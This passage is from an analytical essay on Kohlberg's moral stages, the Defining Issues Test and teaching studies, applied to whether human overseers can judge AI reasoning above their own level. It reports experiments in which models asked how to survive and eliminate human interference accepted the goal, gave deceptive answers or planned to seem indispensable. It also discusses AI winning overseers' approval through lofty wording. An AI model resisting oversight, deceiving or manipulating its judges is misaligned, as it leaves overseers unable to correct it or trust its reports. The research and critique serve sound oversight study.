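A high total score doesn't require people to see each stage as better than the one below. Davison and his co-workers did find support for Kohlberg's order in the ratings. But the oldest group in their data was 25 seminary students and 15 doctoral students in moral philosophy, who had unusual training in this kind of question.

*Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment* repeated the analysis with 234 people in three equal age groups: 13 to 16, 17 to 19, and 20 or over. Most of the oldest group were graduate students in education. If the stages form an order, ratings of one stage should correlate most strongly with ratings of the stages next to it. The test splits stage 5 into two parts, and ratings of stage 3 correlated almost as strongly with ratings of the first part (0.62) as with ratings of stage 4 (0.63).

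The researchers also looked for a single scale that would order both the stages and the people by development. The second half of stage 5 landed at the bottom, below stage 2. The oldest and youngest groups had nearly the same average position, although the older people should have been further along. They concluded that the stages had no clear order, and they blamed the test rather than Kohlberg's theory.

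Their result is weaker evidence against the order of the stages than this conclusion suggests. Apart from the misplaced half of stage 5, the positions on the line follow Kohlberg's order, though stage 4 and the first half of stage 5 almost coincide. The Dutch students in the sorting study could not separate stages 4 and 5 either. All the ratings also correlated positively with each other, perhaps because some people rate every consideration as important. That habit would hide some of the differences between stages, whereas sorting forces people to choose. The lack of any difference between the age groups is harder to explain away.

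Rest and colleagues no longer distinguish all of Kohlberg's stages in the test. In their data, stages 2 and 3 merge into one way of thinking, centred on the interests of the people involved. Stage 4 forms a second, which they call maintaining norms, and they treat stages 5 and 6 as a third, which they call postconventional. The test can therefore show which of these three kinds of reasoning a person favours, but not whether they prefer reasoning one or two stages above their own.

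### Lofty items that mean nothing

People might also favour stage 5 considerations because they like the abstract language. To guard against this, the Defining Issues Test includes a few items that sound profound but mean nothing. One such item, about Heinz, is whether "the essence of living is more encompassing than the termination of dying". If a participant ranks too many of these items among the most important, the scorer concludes that they are responding to style and discards the questionnaire.

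A meaningless item uses the vocabulary and tone of a high-stage argument but contains no argument. People have good reason to pass over it if they are trying to understand the considerations, but not if they are drawn to impressive wording. The items therefore test the claim that people give low ratings to whatever makes no sense to them.

Nonsense items detect only a strong preference for lofty language. A participant might reject obvious nonsense and still choose the grander of two meaningful arguments. Researchers could test for this weaker bias by writing arguments from several stages in both plain and elevated language and seeing whether people's preferences follow the argument or the wording. The higher-stage statements in the sorting study were worded fairly plainly, which offers some reassurance that lofty language didn't drive its results.

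The number of people who fail the test's reliability checks is an upper limit on the number excluded for endorsing meaningless items. In *DIT2*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) gave the original test and a revised version to 200 people, from ninth-graders to students in graduate and professional schools. The original checks rejected 46 people (23 percent), and the new checks rejected only 8. Both sets of checks also look for other signs of unreliable answers, so the share who failed because of meaningless items could be much smaller. Some of those who passed may still have endorsed one or two such items. The difference between the two counts for the same people also shows how much the result depends on how the researchers define an unreliable answer.

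Psychologists can leave such people out of their analysis, but AI developers train their systems on the verdicts of whoever they have hired, so a taste for impressive language would become part of the training signal. Developers could borrow the test's idea and occasionally show overseers a fluent but meaningless answer. An overseer who often approves of such answers is probably judging other answers by their style too.

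### Politics as a rival explanation

Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) applied their political explanation of the higher stages specifically to this test. In *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999) quote Emler and colleagues' view that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing". On this account, conservatives and liberals may understand each other's arguments equally well, and liberals get higher scores only because the test counts their answers as more advanced.

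Emler and his colleagues supported this with an experiment in which students took the test once as themselves and once as they thought a political radical or a conservative would. Right-wing and moderate students scored higher when they answered as a radical. If their original scores had reflected a limit on what they could understand, a change of role should not have raised them.

In an earlier experiment by McGeorge (1975), by contrast, students who tried to give the most morally principled answers did not raise their scores, though students who tried to do badly could lower them. The two results may differ because most people already choose the answers they consider best, so telling them to be more principled gives them no new guidance, while telling them to answer like a radical does.

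It is less clear what the role-playing students understood. They may have followed the stage 5 arguments but normally disagreed with them, as Emler's account implies, or they may only have recognised which phrases a radical would like. Either would raise their scores, because test-takers never have to explain their choices. The second possibility is worse for oversight, since an AI system could win a judge's approval by using phrases the judge associates with good people or causes.

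Rest and his co-workers reply that moral development and political position are separate but related dimensions. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) points out that people on the left can follow convention too, and gives political correctness as an example. There are also postconventional thinkers outside the liberal left, such as the libertarian Robert Nozick. Rest and his co-workers accept that test scores typically correlate with political attitudes at 0.40 to 0.65. Their explanation is that people who start to hold authorities and laws to account often find liberal positions more congenial.

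Narvaez and colleagues tested whether the two could be separated in practice. They studied 96 members of two churches in Minnesota, one conservative and one liberal. Participants took the Defining Issues Test, placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, and answered questions about their religious beliefs. They also gave their opinions on 40 statements about rights, on issues such as free speech, abortion and religion in public schools.

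Support for these rights correlated at 0.65 with test scores and at 0.52 with membership of the liberal church. Test scores, political identity and religious fundamentalism each helped predict people's opinions, and together accounted for 62 percent of the variation. In a second study, with 62 university students, the same three measures accounted for 68 percent. This time political identity had about twice the weight of the test score.

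These results show that the test measures something that a person's political label does not, but they don't show that it is moral development. A single five-point question is a crude measure of a person's politics, and two people who both call themselves moderate may disagree about free speech or abortion. If the test captured these finer political differences, it would predict opinions on rights better than the label alone, which is what Narvaez and colleagues found. Showing that the test predicts something that isn't political would help answer Emler.

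The choice of scale can also create the appearance of political bias. *The Influence of Political Ideology on DIT Scores* re-examines a finding by Fisher and Sweeney that seemed to reveal a political ideology built into the test. It uses data from 115 students and a nine-point scale of political orientation, and suggests that the finding may have resulted from Fisher and Sweeney's seven-point scale.

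The link between test scores and comprehension is a stronger reply to Emler. *Alchemy and Beyond* reports that scores still correlated with moral comprehension at 0.51 after researchers controlled for verbal ability. Emler's account does not obviously explain why liberals would be better at identifying the main point of a paragraph, unless the paragraphs mostly contain arguments they already know. Education is weaker evidence because, although it accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in scores across large mixed samples, it may change people's politics as well as their reasoning.

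Emler's objection applies to stages 4 and 5, which the Dutch students could not reliably tell apart by sophistication. A judge choosing between two arguments at that level may well choose the one that fits their politics. But the objection doesn't explain why 14-year-olds put stage 1 below stage 2, or why older students rank the stages in order up to stage 4.

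## Whether teaching and support move the limit

The paraphrase and sorting experiments measured people only once, so they can't show whether someone who fails to follow an argument two stages above their own has reached a fixed ceiling or could still learn to follow it. Stage theory favours the second reading, since it describes people moving up through the stages, and adults continue to do so. Berkowitz (1981), in *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion*, cites Rest's finding that moral development continues for as long as education does. But an overseer may have to judge a system before further education could help, so it matters how far and how quickly teaching can move a person, and whether help at the moment of judging could have the same effect.

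Rest's 1973 results suggest that the limit moves, because the statements people could follow depended largely on the reasoning they had begun to use themselves. Among participants who gave a substantial share of their own answers above their main stage, 84 percent could also follow statements from above it, compared with only 30 percent of the other participants.

### Hearing higher-stage arguments once

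Turiel ran the first experimental test in 1966. He exposed children to arguments one stage below their own, one stage above or two stages above, and compared these children with a control group. He concluded that only the arguments one stage above led to development, and that the children who changed moved to the next stage. If he was right, people shown reasoning two stages above their own gain little or nothing from it.

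Berkowitz explains why the experiment can't support such a firm conclusion. The children who heard arguments one stage up stayed roughly where they were while the control group slipped back, and Turiel counted the difference as a gain. Subtracting the control group's change is normal practice, and it makes sense if taking the test twice lowers everyone's score. Even then, the arguments only kept the children from slipping. Turiel also gave them a single session, which is very little for a process that normally takes years, so the poor result for arguments two stages up is weak evidence about the effect of longer exposure.

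In 1973, Charles Keasey tested some participants one day after they had heard the arguments and others after two weeks. Those who had heard reasoning one stage above their own showed the most development after one day, but no more than anyone else after two weeks. The participants tested after one day may simply have been repeating arguments they still remembered. A developer who tests overseers at the end of a training session could easily mistake the same effect for learning.

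Walker returned to the two-stage case in *The Sequentiality of Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (1982). Children who heard reasoning two stages above their own advanced about as well as those who heard it one stage above, but neither group advanced past the next stage.

This is surprising if the children couldn't understand what they heard, but Rest's comprehension studies suggest an explanation. According to Berkowitz, participants who encountered reasoning above their own level sometimes turned it into reasoning one stage above their own. A child at stage 2 might hear a stage 4 argument about law and social order and conclude that good people keep rules because others are counting on them. The child has misunderstood the argument but arrived at a stage 3 idea, which is new to them.

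That is progress for a pupil but risky for an overseer, because someone who has just learned something real may well believe they have understood the argument they were asked to judge.

### Discussion over weeks and months

Moshe Blatt, a student of Kohlberg's, tried a longer treatment, leading classroom discussions of moral dilemmas over 12 weeks. Crain reports that more than half of the pupils moved up a full stage. Later attempts to repeat this result, some with longer programmes, usually produced gains of a third of a stage or less, though these were still larger than in control groups.

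Teachers concluded that they should argue one stage above their class, but Blatt himself seems not to have done this. Blatt and Kohlberg printed excerpts from two of the discussions in their 1975 report, and Berkowitz searched them for higher-stage arguments from the leader. In these excerpts, Blatt mostly pointed out contradictions, exaggerated what pupils had said, and raised awkward considerations. None of his remarks was developed enough for a scorer to assign it clearly to a stage. Blatt and Kohlberg also found that middle-class children gained almost as much from discussions with no leader.

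If the leader did not supply the higher reasoning, the other pupils probably did. Anne Colby and her colleagues found that classes with a wider mix of stages developed more. Berkowitz, John Gibbs and John Broughton (1980) then tried to find the best distance in stage between two people in a discussion. They paired undergraduates by their main stage and any other stage that made up at least 20 percent of their reasoning. The pairs discussed written dilemmas five times over about two months, without the experimenter in the room.

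Students developed most when their partner was a third of a stage above them. For example, the student might reason entirely at stage 3, while the partner reasons mainly at stage 3 but gives at least 20 percent of their answers at stage 4. Partners at the same stage, or two-thirds of a stage to a full stage ahead, helped less. The researchers concluded that a gap of a third of a stage offers the best combination of shared and new reasoning.

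No pair in this experiment had a gap close to two stages, and such a pair would have been hard to arrange among ordinary students. Only 1 of 82 undergraduates scored above stage 4, and that student scored lower at the follow-up. Only 17 showed more than the beginnings of stage 4 reasoning. The results therefore don't show whether a partner two stages ahead would help, but the smaller benefit from partners two-thirds of a stage or more ahead is discouraging.

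The children in Walker's study did benefit from a two-stage gap, perhaps because they heard prepared arguments and could take in whatever they were ready for. In a conversation, a partner who reasons very differently may keep objecting to points the listener thought were settled.

Each of these programmes raises reasoning by a third of a stage, so closing a two-stage gap would take six of them, assuming the gains kept adding up, which none of these studies established. The programmes also depend on somebody in the group already using the higher reasoning. A mixed team of overseers could probably raise its weaker members towards the level of its strongest, but it could not raise anyone to a kind of reasoning that no member had begun to use.

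### Performance with and without support

Kurt Fischer, a developmental psychologist, argued that a person performs at different levels depending on the help available. In his skill theory, people's functional level is the one they reach by themselves in ordinary conditions. Their optimal level is the highest they reach with strong support, for example just after someone has shown them a good answer or reminded them of its main parts. They soon fall back to a lower level when the support ends.

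Differences in support could also explain why people can restate arguments from the next stage up, since a paraphrase test gives them a finished argument to work from and Kohlberg's interview does not. Fischer, Karen Kitchener and their co-workers found that students showed a higher level of reflective judgment when they first read model answers and explained them in their own words.

*Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System (HCSS)* (Commons, Miller and colleagues, 2005) defines a person's stage of performance by the most hierarchically complex task the person completes. Completing a task means little unless the researcher also knows how much help the person had, so Commons grades support on a separate scale. With the most support, someone moves the person through every step. With less, the person follows spoken instructions or copies a demonstration. The next level is solving the problem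 unaided, and the one after that is finding the problem.

When a system explains a proof and an overseer approves each line, the overseer is close to following instructions. Studying one worked case and then judging a similar one is copying a demonstration. But overseers will often need to find flaws that nobody has mentioned, because a system seeking approval has no reason to point out its own mistakes.

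Whether supported performance counts as understanding depends on what the support provides. When a teacher announces each step of a long division, a pupil can get the right answer, but the teacher is organising the work. If the teacher announced the steps in the wrong order, the pupil would follow them in that order. A pupil who works alone with a multiplication table has less to remember but still decides what to do next, and so understands long division in a way that the first pupil does not.

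This suggests putting a mistake into the help to see whether the person objects. An overseer who accepts a system's explanation as readily with the mistake as without it is relying on the system to do the organising.

Overseers can still use support, just as a doctor can look up a drug interaction without being a worse doctor. But their verdict is then only as reliable as the source of the help, and an overseer who needs the system's own explanation to judge its answer is less independent of the system.

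### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The closest thing to an experiment in teaching people ideas from a superhuman system comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not have, and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

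They began with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, on the assumption that the stronger version had learned something there that the weaker one had not. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a concept vector *v*, a list of weights on the network's internal activity, by solving

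minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activity at step *t* of the chosen line and *z*ₜ⁻ is its activity at the same step of a rejected line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strongly present throughout the chosen line as in the rejected line. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality reverses. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, keeps the concept simple by setting most of the weights to zero.

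The researchers then filtered the candidates. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not learned a concept, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on new ones. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

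Each grandmaster first looked for the best move in positions that illustrated three or four concepts, with four positions per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
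|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The changes in the table follow from the counts. The published figure for the fourth player is 6 points, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16.

The players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Because players solve whole numbers of puzzles, 8 rises and 2 falls that add up to 11 extra puzzles must give a standard error of at least about 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, instead of seven. This is still reasonable evidence that the players improved, but it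 doesn't show what caused the improvement.

The study had no control group of grandmasters who learned from unrelated AlphaZero positions, so some of the players' improvement could have come from practice, or from learning to look for strange moves in general. The researchers did run this comparison with the AI student, which learned much more about a concept from positions chosen to illustrate it than from random ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves, though they think this less likely in players who look for hidden ideas all the time. They call the result a proof of concept. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the study, concluded more boldly that AlphaZero's extra knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The filters had already removed nearly every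 candidate concept, so the experiment can support that conclusion only for a small and unusually teachable selection.

The players' comments show that a player can find the right move without fully understanding the idea behind it, or notice the idea and still play something else. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before any teaching but missed a quiet queen move that was part of the plan behind it. In a later position for the same concept, this player considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because it seemed to let the opponent keep an extra pawn. Other players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Because only correct moves counted, the first player got credit for an idea only partly understood, while the others got no credit for what they had noticed.

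The experiment also probably did not cross a stage gap. The concepts mostly combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules of good play, such as giving up the queen for a slow positional advantage. The researchers chose grandmasters because AlphaZero's knowledge might lie within these players' zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Grandmasters may have been close enough to AlphaZero to learn from a few examples, but most overseers will not be among the best in the world at what they oversee.

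### Learning more from superhuman systems

Go players have had years to learn from such systems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues that found human play improved after AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, as players moved away from traditional strategies. Models can now explain their moves in English, which the system that taught the grandmasters could not do.

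When a new concept is explained in ordinary language, a listener can mistake it for an old one, as the paraphrase experiments would suggest. Schut and colleagues point out that any description of a new concept will resemble descriptions of old ones, because the words already have meanings. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes inventing new words for what people and machines need to discuss. With a new word, the listener at least knows there is something to learn, but somebody still has to teach its meaning.

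*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes how that might work. The system gives examples of one of its concepts and quizzes the learner to find gaps in their understanding. The learner then predicts whether the concept applies to cases they have not seen. This tests their grasp of the concept more directly than asking for the best move, because finding the best move also depends on calculation and nerve.

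Some of what makes a system strong may remain hard to teach. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in the model's early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. A teacher who starts from familiar concepts may therefore leave out much of what matters, although people might still be able to learn what the deeper layers represent.

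### Training overseers when the system is the teacher

If an overseer lacks knowledge, a good explanation and some practice may be enough, but changing the stage at which someone reasons takes months, and the gains are small. Developers would therefore do better to look for people who already use some of the reasoning they will have to judge, and to train them in groups with slightly more advanced colleagues. A few weeks after the training, developers should test the overseers on new cases, without help.

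This works only as long as some person can teach the reasoning. Once a system reasons in a way that nobody else does, it may be the only teacher available, and the overseer will be learning from the system they are supposed to judge. In the AlphaZero study, AlphaZero supplied both the lessons and the correct answers, so the grandmasters' scores would have gone up even if it had taught them a bad idea and they had adopted it. They would probably have noticed, since they could analyse the positions themselves. Anyone can also check a chess move by playing on or asking another program, but an overseer judging a long legal or moral argument has no such check.

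Learners' own sense of how much they have learned is also a poor safeguard. Berkowitz cites an experiment by Moran and Joniak (1979) in which people preferred lower-stage moral arguments to higher-stage ones when the lower-stage arguments were worded more elaborately. A system that explains itself impressively could leave overseers feeling that they have learned a great deal when they have not.

Developers could depend less on the strongest system by using a weaker one as the teacher, provided people have already checked the weaker system thoroughly. The weaker system would also be closer to the learner's level, which helped in the student discussions. Developers could test the training by comparing trained and untrained overseers on questions whose answers they know from another source. If the training makes overseers agree more often with the system they oversee, including when that system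 is wrong, it has made them worse at their job. But this test only works on questions people can already settle, so it can't confirm that the overseers' new skill extends to the harder questions they were trained for.

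## Whether an AI system can be placed on a human stage scale

The concern that an AI system could be at a higher stage than its overseers assumes that it can be at a stage at all. People take years to move from one of Kohlberg's stages to the next, whereas a language model learns from text by people at many stages and can imitate all of them. Researchers have still trained models to answer at the top of Kohlberg's scale and given them tests designed for people. The models score very high, but it is hard to say what the scores mean.

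### Training a model to answer at stage 6

Endo (2025), in *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth*, argues that ordinary training adds to a model's knowledge and skills without improving the perspective behind its judgments. Endo wants to train that perspective directly, towards a cooperative outlook that fewer than 1 percent of adults are said to reach. If this worked, nearly every human overseer would be at a lower stage than the system.

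The method uses the model's own answers, in six steps:

1. A language model writes a scenario that contains a moral dilemma.
2. The model in training, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, describes what it would do and why.
3. It reads an explanation of Kohlberg's six stages and decides which stage its answer shows.
4. It rewrites the answer as it might look from a higher stage.
5. Endo trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers.
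6. Endo then trains it on pairs of original and rewritten answers, which makes answers like the rewritten one more likely and answers like the original less likely.

To test the result, Endo gave new dilemmas to the original model and to the models after steps 5 and 6. A language model graded the answers by imitating a psychologist's assessment, and developmental psychologists looked over the results. The fully trained model reached stage 6.

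Step 6 assumes that the higher-stage answer is the more appropriate one. If a rewritten answer were loftier but less sensible, the training would reward it anyway. A language model also wrote the target answers and graded the outcome, so the result mainly shows that GPT-4o learned to write answers that a language model classifies as stage 6. The psychologists provided the only outside check, and they were checking for stage 6, which Kohlberg had stopped scoring.

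Endo also told the models to protect their own existence by any means, including deception, and asked how they would eliminate human interference. The original GPT-4o's plan was to control information about itself covertly. The trained model's answer, which referred to universal values and coexistence, was clearly better. But it still accepted the goal, and its plan included trying to have the model's existence "perceived as natural and indispensable".

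Endo's follow-up, *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* (2026), applied the method to three families of models, explicitly targeting stage 6. GPT-4o wrote 50 dilemmas and stage 6 answers to them, and experts checked both. After training, two experts in Kohlberg's scoring method graded the models' answers to 20 new dilemmas. The experts' grades agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models also answered 40 prompts that gave them permission to deceive people for survival or power.

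| Model | Average stage before training | Average stage after training | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Japanese | 4.7 | 6.0 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-4o, in English | 4.9 | 6.0 | 9 of 40 |
| Llama3-70B | 5.1 | 5.6 | 35 of 40 |
| Llama3-3B | 5.0 | 5.8 | 30 of 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 | 5.7 | 15 of 40 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 | 5.8 | 20 of 40 |

Every model's stage score went up, but only GPT-4o behaved better. Its deceptive answers fell from 25 to 5 in Japanese and from 18 to 9 in English. The Llama models kept deceiving at a high rate. The Qwen models gave more deceptive answers (up from 9 to 15 and from 16 to 20), though chance could explain increases of this size.

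Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, has 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), yet it ended with a higher stage score than a Llama model more than a hundred times its size. It also gave deceptive answers to half of the prompts. These results suggest that the score measures a way of writing that 50 examples can teach, rather than how well a model reasons.

Endo attributes the difference in behaviour mainly to the depth of the training. Endo trained only a small set of parameters added to Llama and Qwen, but trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which probably changed the whole model. GPT-4o had also written the answers that all the models learned from, which may have given it an advantage, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

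The deception counts are also less certain than the stage scores, because Endo did not measure how often the two reviewers agreed on what was deceptive. Endo says the Qwen models learned to justify bad plans in ethical language, and quotes an answer in which one proposes to maximise its power and influence on a foundation of "universal ethical principles". That answer is a lot like the one Endo presented as a success in 2025. In both, the model accepts a self-interested goal and describes a respectable way to pursue it.

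### The scores of ordinary models

Models also score high without any such training. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric*, gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, and collected more than 600 answers. A language model classified 86 percent of the answers as stage 5 or 6 and only 10 percent as stage 4. The researchers put about half of human answers at stage 4. Even a small model with 8 billion parameters averaged 5.17.

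Models also score near the top on the Defining Issues Test, in which the test-taker ranks ready-made considerations. In August 2025, Han and Chua gave the revised version to four chatbots ten times each (*Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, 2026). The average P scores, which reflect the weight given to stage 5 and 6 considerations, ranged from 57.6 to 63.8. All four chatbots were consistently classified as the most advanced of the test's seven types. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) reports an informal trial two years earlier in which ChatGPT scored 45.83 on a simpler version of the test, slightly below the undergraduate median of 50.

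Claude 4.1 averaged 57.6, lower than the 63.0 of its predecessor, Claude 4. Han and Chua suggest that more frequent adjustments to the newer model's training may explain the drop, but they did not test this. A person's moral stage rarely falls, so if a routine update can lower a model's score, the score probably reflects how the developer tuned the model's answers.

The choice of scale matters even more. Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026), in *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, used Kegan's stages, which concern what people can step back from and examine. They wrote 20 sentence openings, such as "When a promise is broken...", and had 29 models complete them. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the completions. Larger and newer models tended to score higher, and the leading models averaged 3.97 out of 5.

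The same researchers collected completions from 83 people, mostly from professional and academic networks. These people's average score was 3.44 when rated by language models and 3.62 when rated by humans. On Kohlberg's scale, ordinary models seem to be a stage or more above most adults, while on Kegan's the leading models are about half a stage above a group of educated adults. A developer measuring how far a system was above its overseers would therefore get a different answer from each scale. Xiao and colleagues use "stage" only to describe how a piece of text is structured, and do not claim that models have developmental stages.

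### High-stage wording and high-stage reasoning

Kasat and colleagues think models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way, which they call moral ventriloquism. In their view, training rewards answers that mention rights, dignity and universal principles, so models produce this language whenever they are given a moral dilemma.

Some of their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. They point out that models score almost the same on every dilemma, averaging from 5.28 on one about stolen food to 5.61 on the trolley problem, whereas people's reasoning varies with the topic. But stage theory holds that a stage is a general pattern of thought, so a person who had fully reached stage 5 should also score about the same on every dilemma. They also expect a model that had really developed moral reasoning to show the mix of stages found among people, but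 there is no obvious reason it should, since a single good reasoner wouldn't resemble a whole population either.

The researchers put the most weight on a mismatch between reasons and choices. Some models gave stage 5 or 6 justifications but chose actions that they considered typical of stage 3 or 4. But in Kohlberg's theory, only reasons have a stage, not actions. It would be stronger evidence if a model chose an action that its own argument ruled out.

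Better evidence is that answers in denser, more complex language tended to receive higher stages. Kasat and colleagues also concede a problem that affects every study of this kind. The top of Kohlberg's scale closely resembles what developers train models to say, so a model could score high just because the training and the scoring reward the same language. The models that did the grading had similar training.

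A better test is to change the meaning of a text while keeping most of its words. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an experiment with 30 short moral scenarios, some of which the researchers altered by a single letter. Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". Another scenario changed a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves into one who pays off debts before buying food for their children. People's average moral rating of this person fell from 2.56 to −0.32. The rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, barely changed, from 3.70 to 3.81. The model seems to have responded to the familiar sentence and missed the change. Today's models may well notice it, but the same method would work on longer arguments.

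Models can also write at a requested stage. Xiao and colleagues had Gemini complete their sentence stems in the role of 23 people, at Kegan's stages 2 to 5 and the steps in between. Three leading models, including Gemini, then identified the intended stage in all 138 sets of answers. Human raters saw 46 of the sets and chose the exact intended stage 65 percent of the time. The models have evidently learned similar, clear patterns for how each stage is supposed to sound.

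A model's score shows only the style it uses by default, so it is weak evidence of the model's limits. Sophisticated wording may hide weaker reasoning, and a model that normally writes plainly may be capable of much more complex reasoning.

When people used borrowed phrases, Kohlberg's interviewers asked further questions, and the same approach could work with models. Kasat and colleagues propose dilemmas in which the most principled-sounding answer leads to the wrong action. These should distinguish models that follow their own arguments from those that have only learned the wording, which should choose the principled-sounding answer. An overseer would learn more from these dilemmas than from a stage score.

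### Whether scorers can recognise a stage above their own

All these studies rely on a grader, and graders may be subject to the one-stage limit too. A grader at stage 3 might then mistake a stage 5 answer for a simpler one.

In *Layers of Structure* (Jean Piaget Society, 2001), the psychologist Theo Dawson studied how expert scorers work. Eight scorers thought aloud as they assigned stages to up to 42 interview passages. Two used Kohlberg's system and a related one about the good life. The other six scored by hierarchical complexity, which is based on how an argument's parts are organised, whatever its topic. On average, scorers from the two groups were within one stage of each other 97.6 percent of the time and within half a stage 71.4 percent of the time.

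That is good agreement for most purposes. But scorers from different groups disagreed by more than half a stage on over a quarter of their comparisons, and an error that large matters when looking for a gap of one or two stages.

One interviewee said that life would be "richer with education" because your mind would be open to more things. All eight scorers placed this statement at the equivalent of Kohlberg's stage 3. Two remarked that a rich life and an open mind could be more advanced ideas, but they found no evidence in the passage that the speaker meant them that way. Dawson warns that speakers can parrot a concept they understand only at a lower level.

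Dawson noticed that some of the most experienced scorers had become "a bit lazy" about analysing structure and relied on features that usually go with a particular stage. This shortcut works well enough with people, who mostly pick up the language of a stage along with its reasoning, but it is much less safe with a model that has been trained on examples of stage 6 language.

The study does not directly test whether people can score reasoning above their own stage, because Dawson didn't measure the scorers' stages. They may be able to, up to a point, because comparing an answer with the sample arguments in Kohlberg's manual gives scorers the kind of support that lets people perform above their usual level. A scorer at stage 4 could probably identify many stage 5 answers this way.

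Somebody has to understand a stage before they can write a manual for it. Kohlberg's manual has no criteria for stage 6, so nobody can use it to score reasoning as stage 6. About a quarter of its criteria for stages 1 and 2 describe more complex reasoning than the stage they were meant for. Dawson thinks this is because Kohlberg's youngest interviewees were already 10, too old to provide suitable examples. Criteria for a stage above every human would have the same weakness, since no human could provide examples.

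Even ordinary human stages are hard to score from short texts. When three raters with basic training scored the 83 people in the sentence-completion study, all three agreed on only 23 people, and they gave three different answers for 8. A language model matched the human label exactly 46 percent of the time and came within half a stage 83 percent of the time. The second figure is weak evidence that the model can score stages, because a grader who always answered "between 3 and 4" would have come within half a stage for 63 of the 75 people on whom at least two raters agreed, or 84 percent.

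### The argument that the gap would be one of kind

An AI system could differ in kind from people without being a step above them on Kohlberg's scale. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that all our ways of holding authorities to account assume cognitive comparability, meaning that those in charge think in roughly the same way as those they govern. A diligent reader could follow a judge's 200-page opinion, even if few people finish it, but a superintelligent system might reason in ways that no reader could follow.

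Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot understand from reasoning that is only hidden from them. Some American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker kept the method secret, but people could have understood it if they had seen it. Better tools for looking inside AI systems could make an opaque system readable, but they would not help if people could see every step of its reasoning and still not understand it.

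Incomprehensible reasoning would also weaken several safeguards at once. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its officials, check whether inflation is on target and replace the people in charge. These checks work separately, so one can make up for another. But each requires somebody who can judge the bank's performance independently. Rost argues that if a system is so far ahead that nobody can do this, all the checks weaken together. An AI developer could face the same problem if its methods of oversight all depend on the same people understanding the same argument.

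Rost does not show that advanced AI would be incomprehensible in this sense. Rost argues that a system whose advantage comes from mental operations people can't perform would lose that advantage if it had to reason in ways they could follow. But a system could also be ahead because it is faster, remembers more or has read more. People could then follow any step of its reasoning, though they might never have time to follow every step.

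The warning about safeguards still applies even if this objection is correct. Rost calls a gap radical once overseers can no longer evaluate the system independently, and a large enough difference in speed and knowledge could also prevent them from doing so.

### Uneven ability as an objection

Placing an AI system above or below people assumes that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no such scale exists. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so any overall score depends on arbitrary choices. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman insight with mistakes few people would make, sometimes within the same subject.

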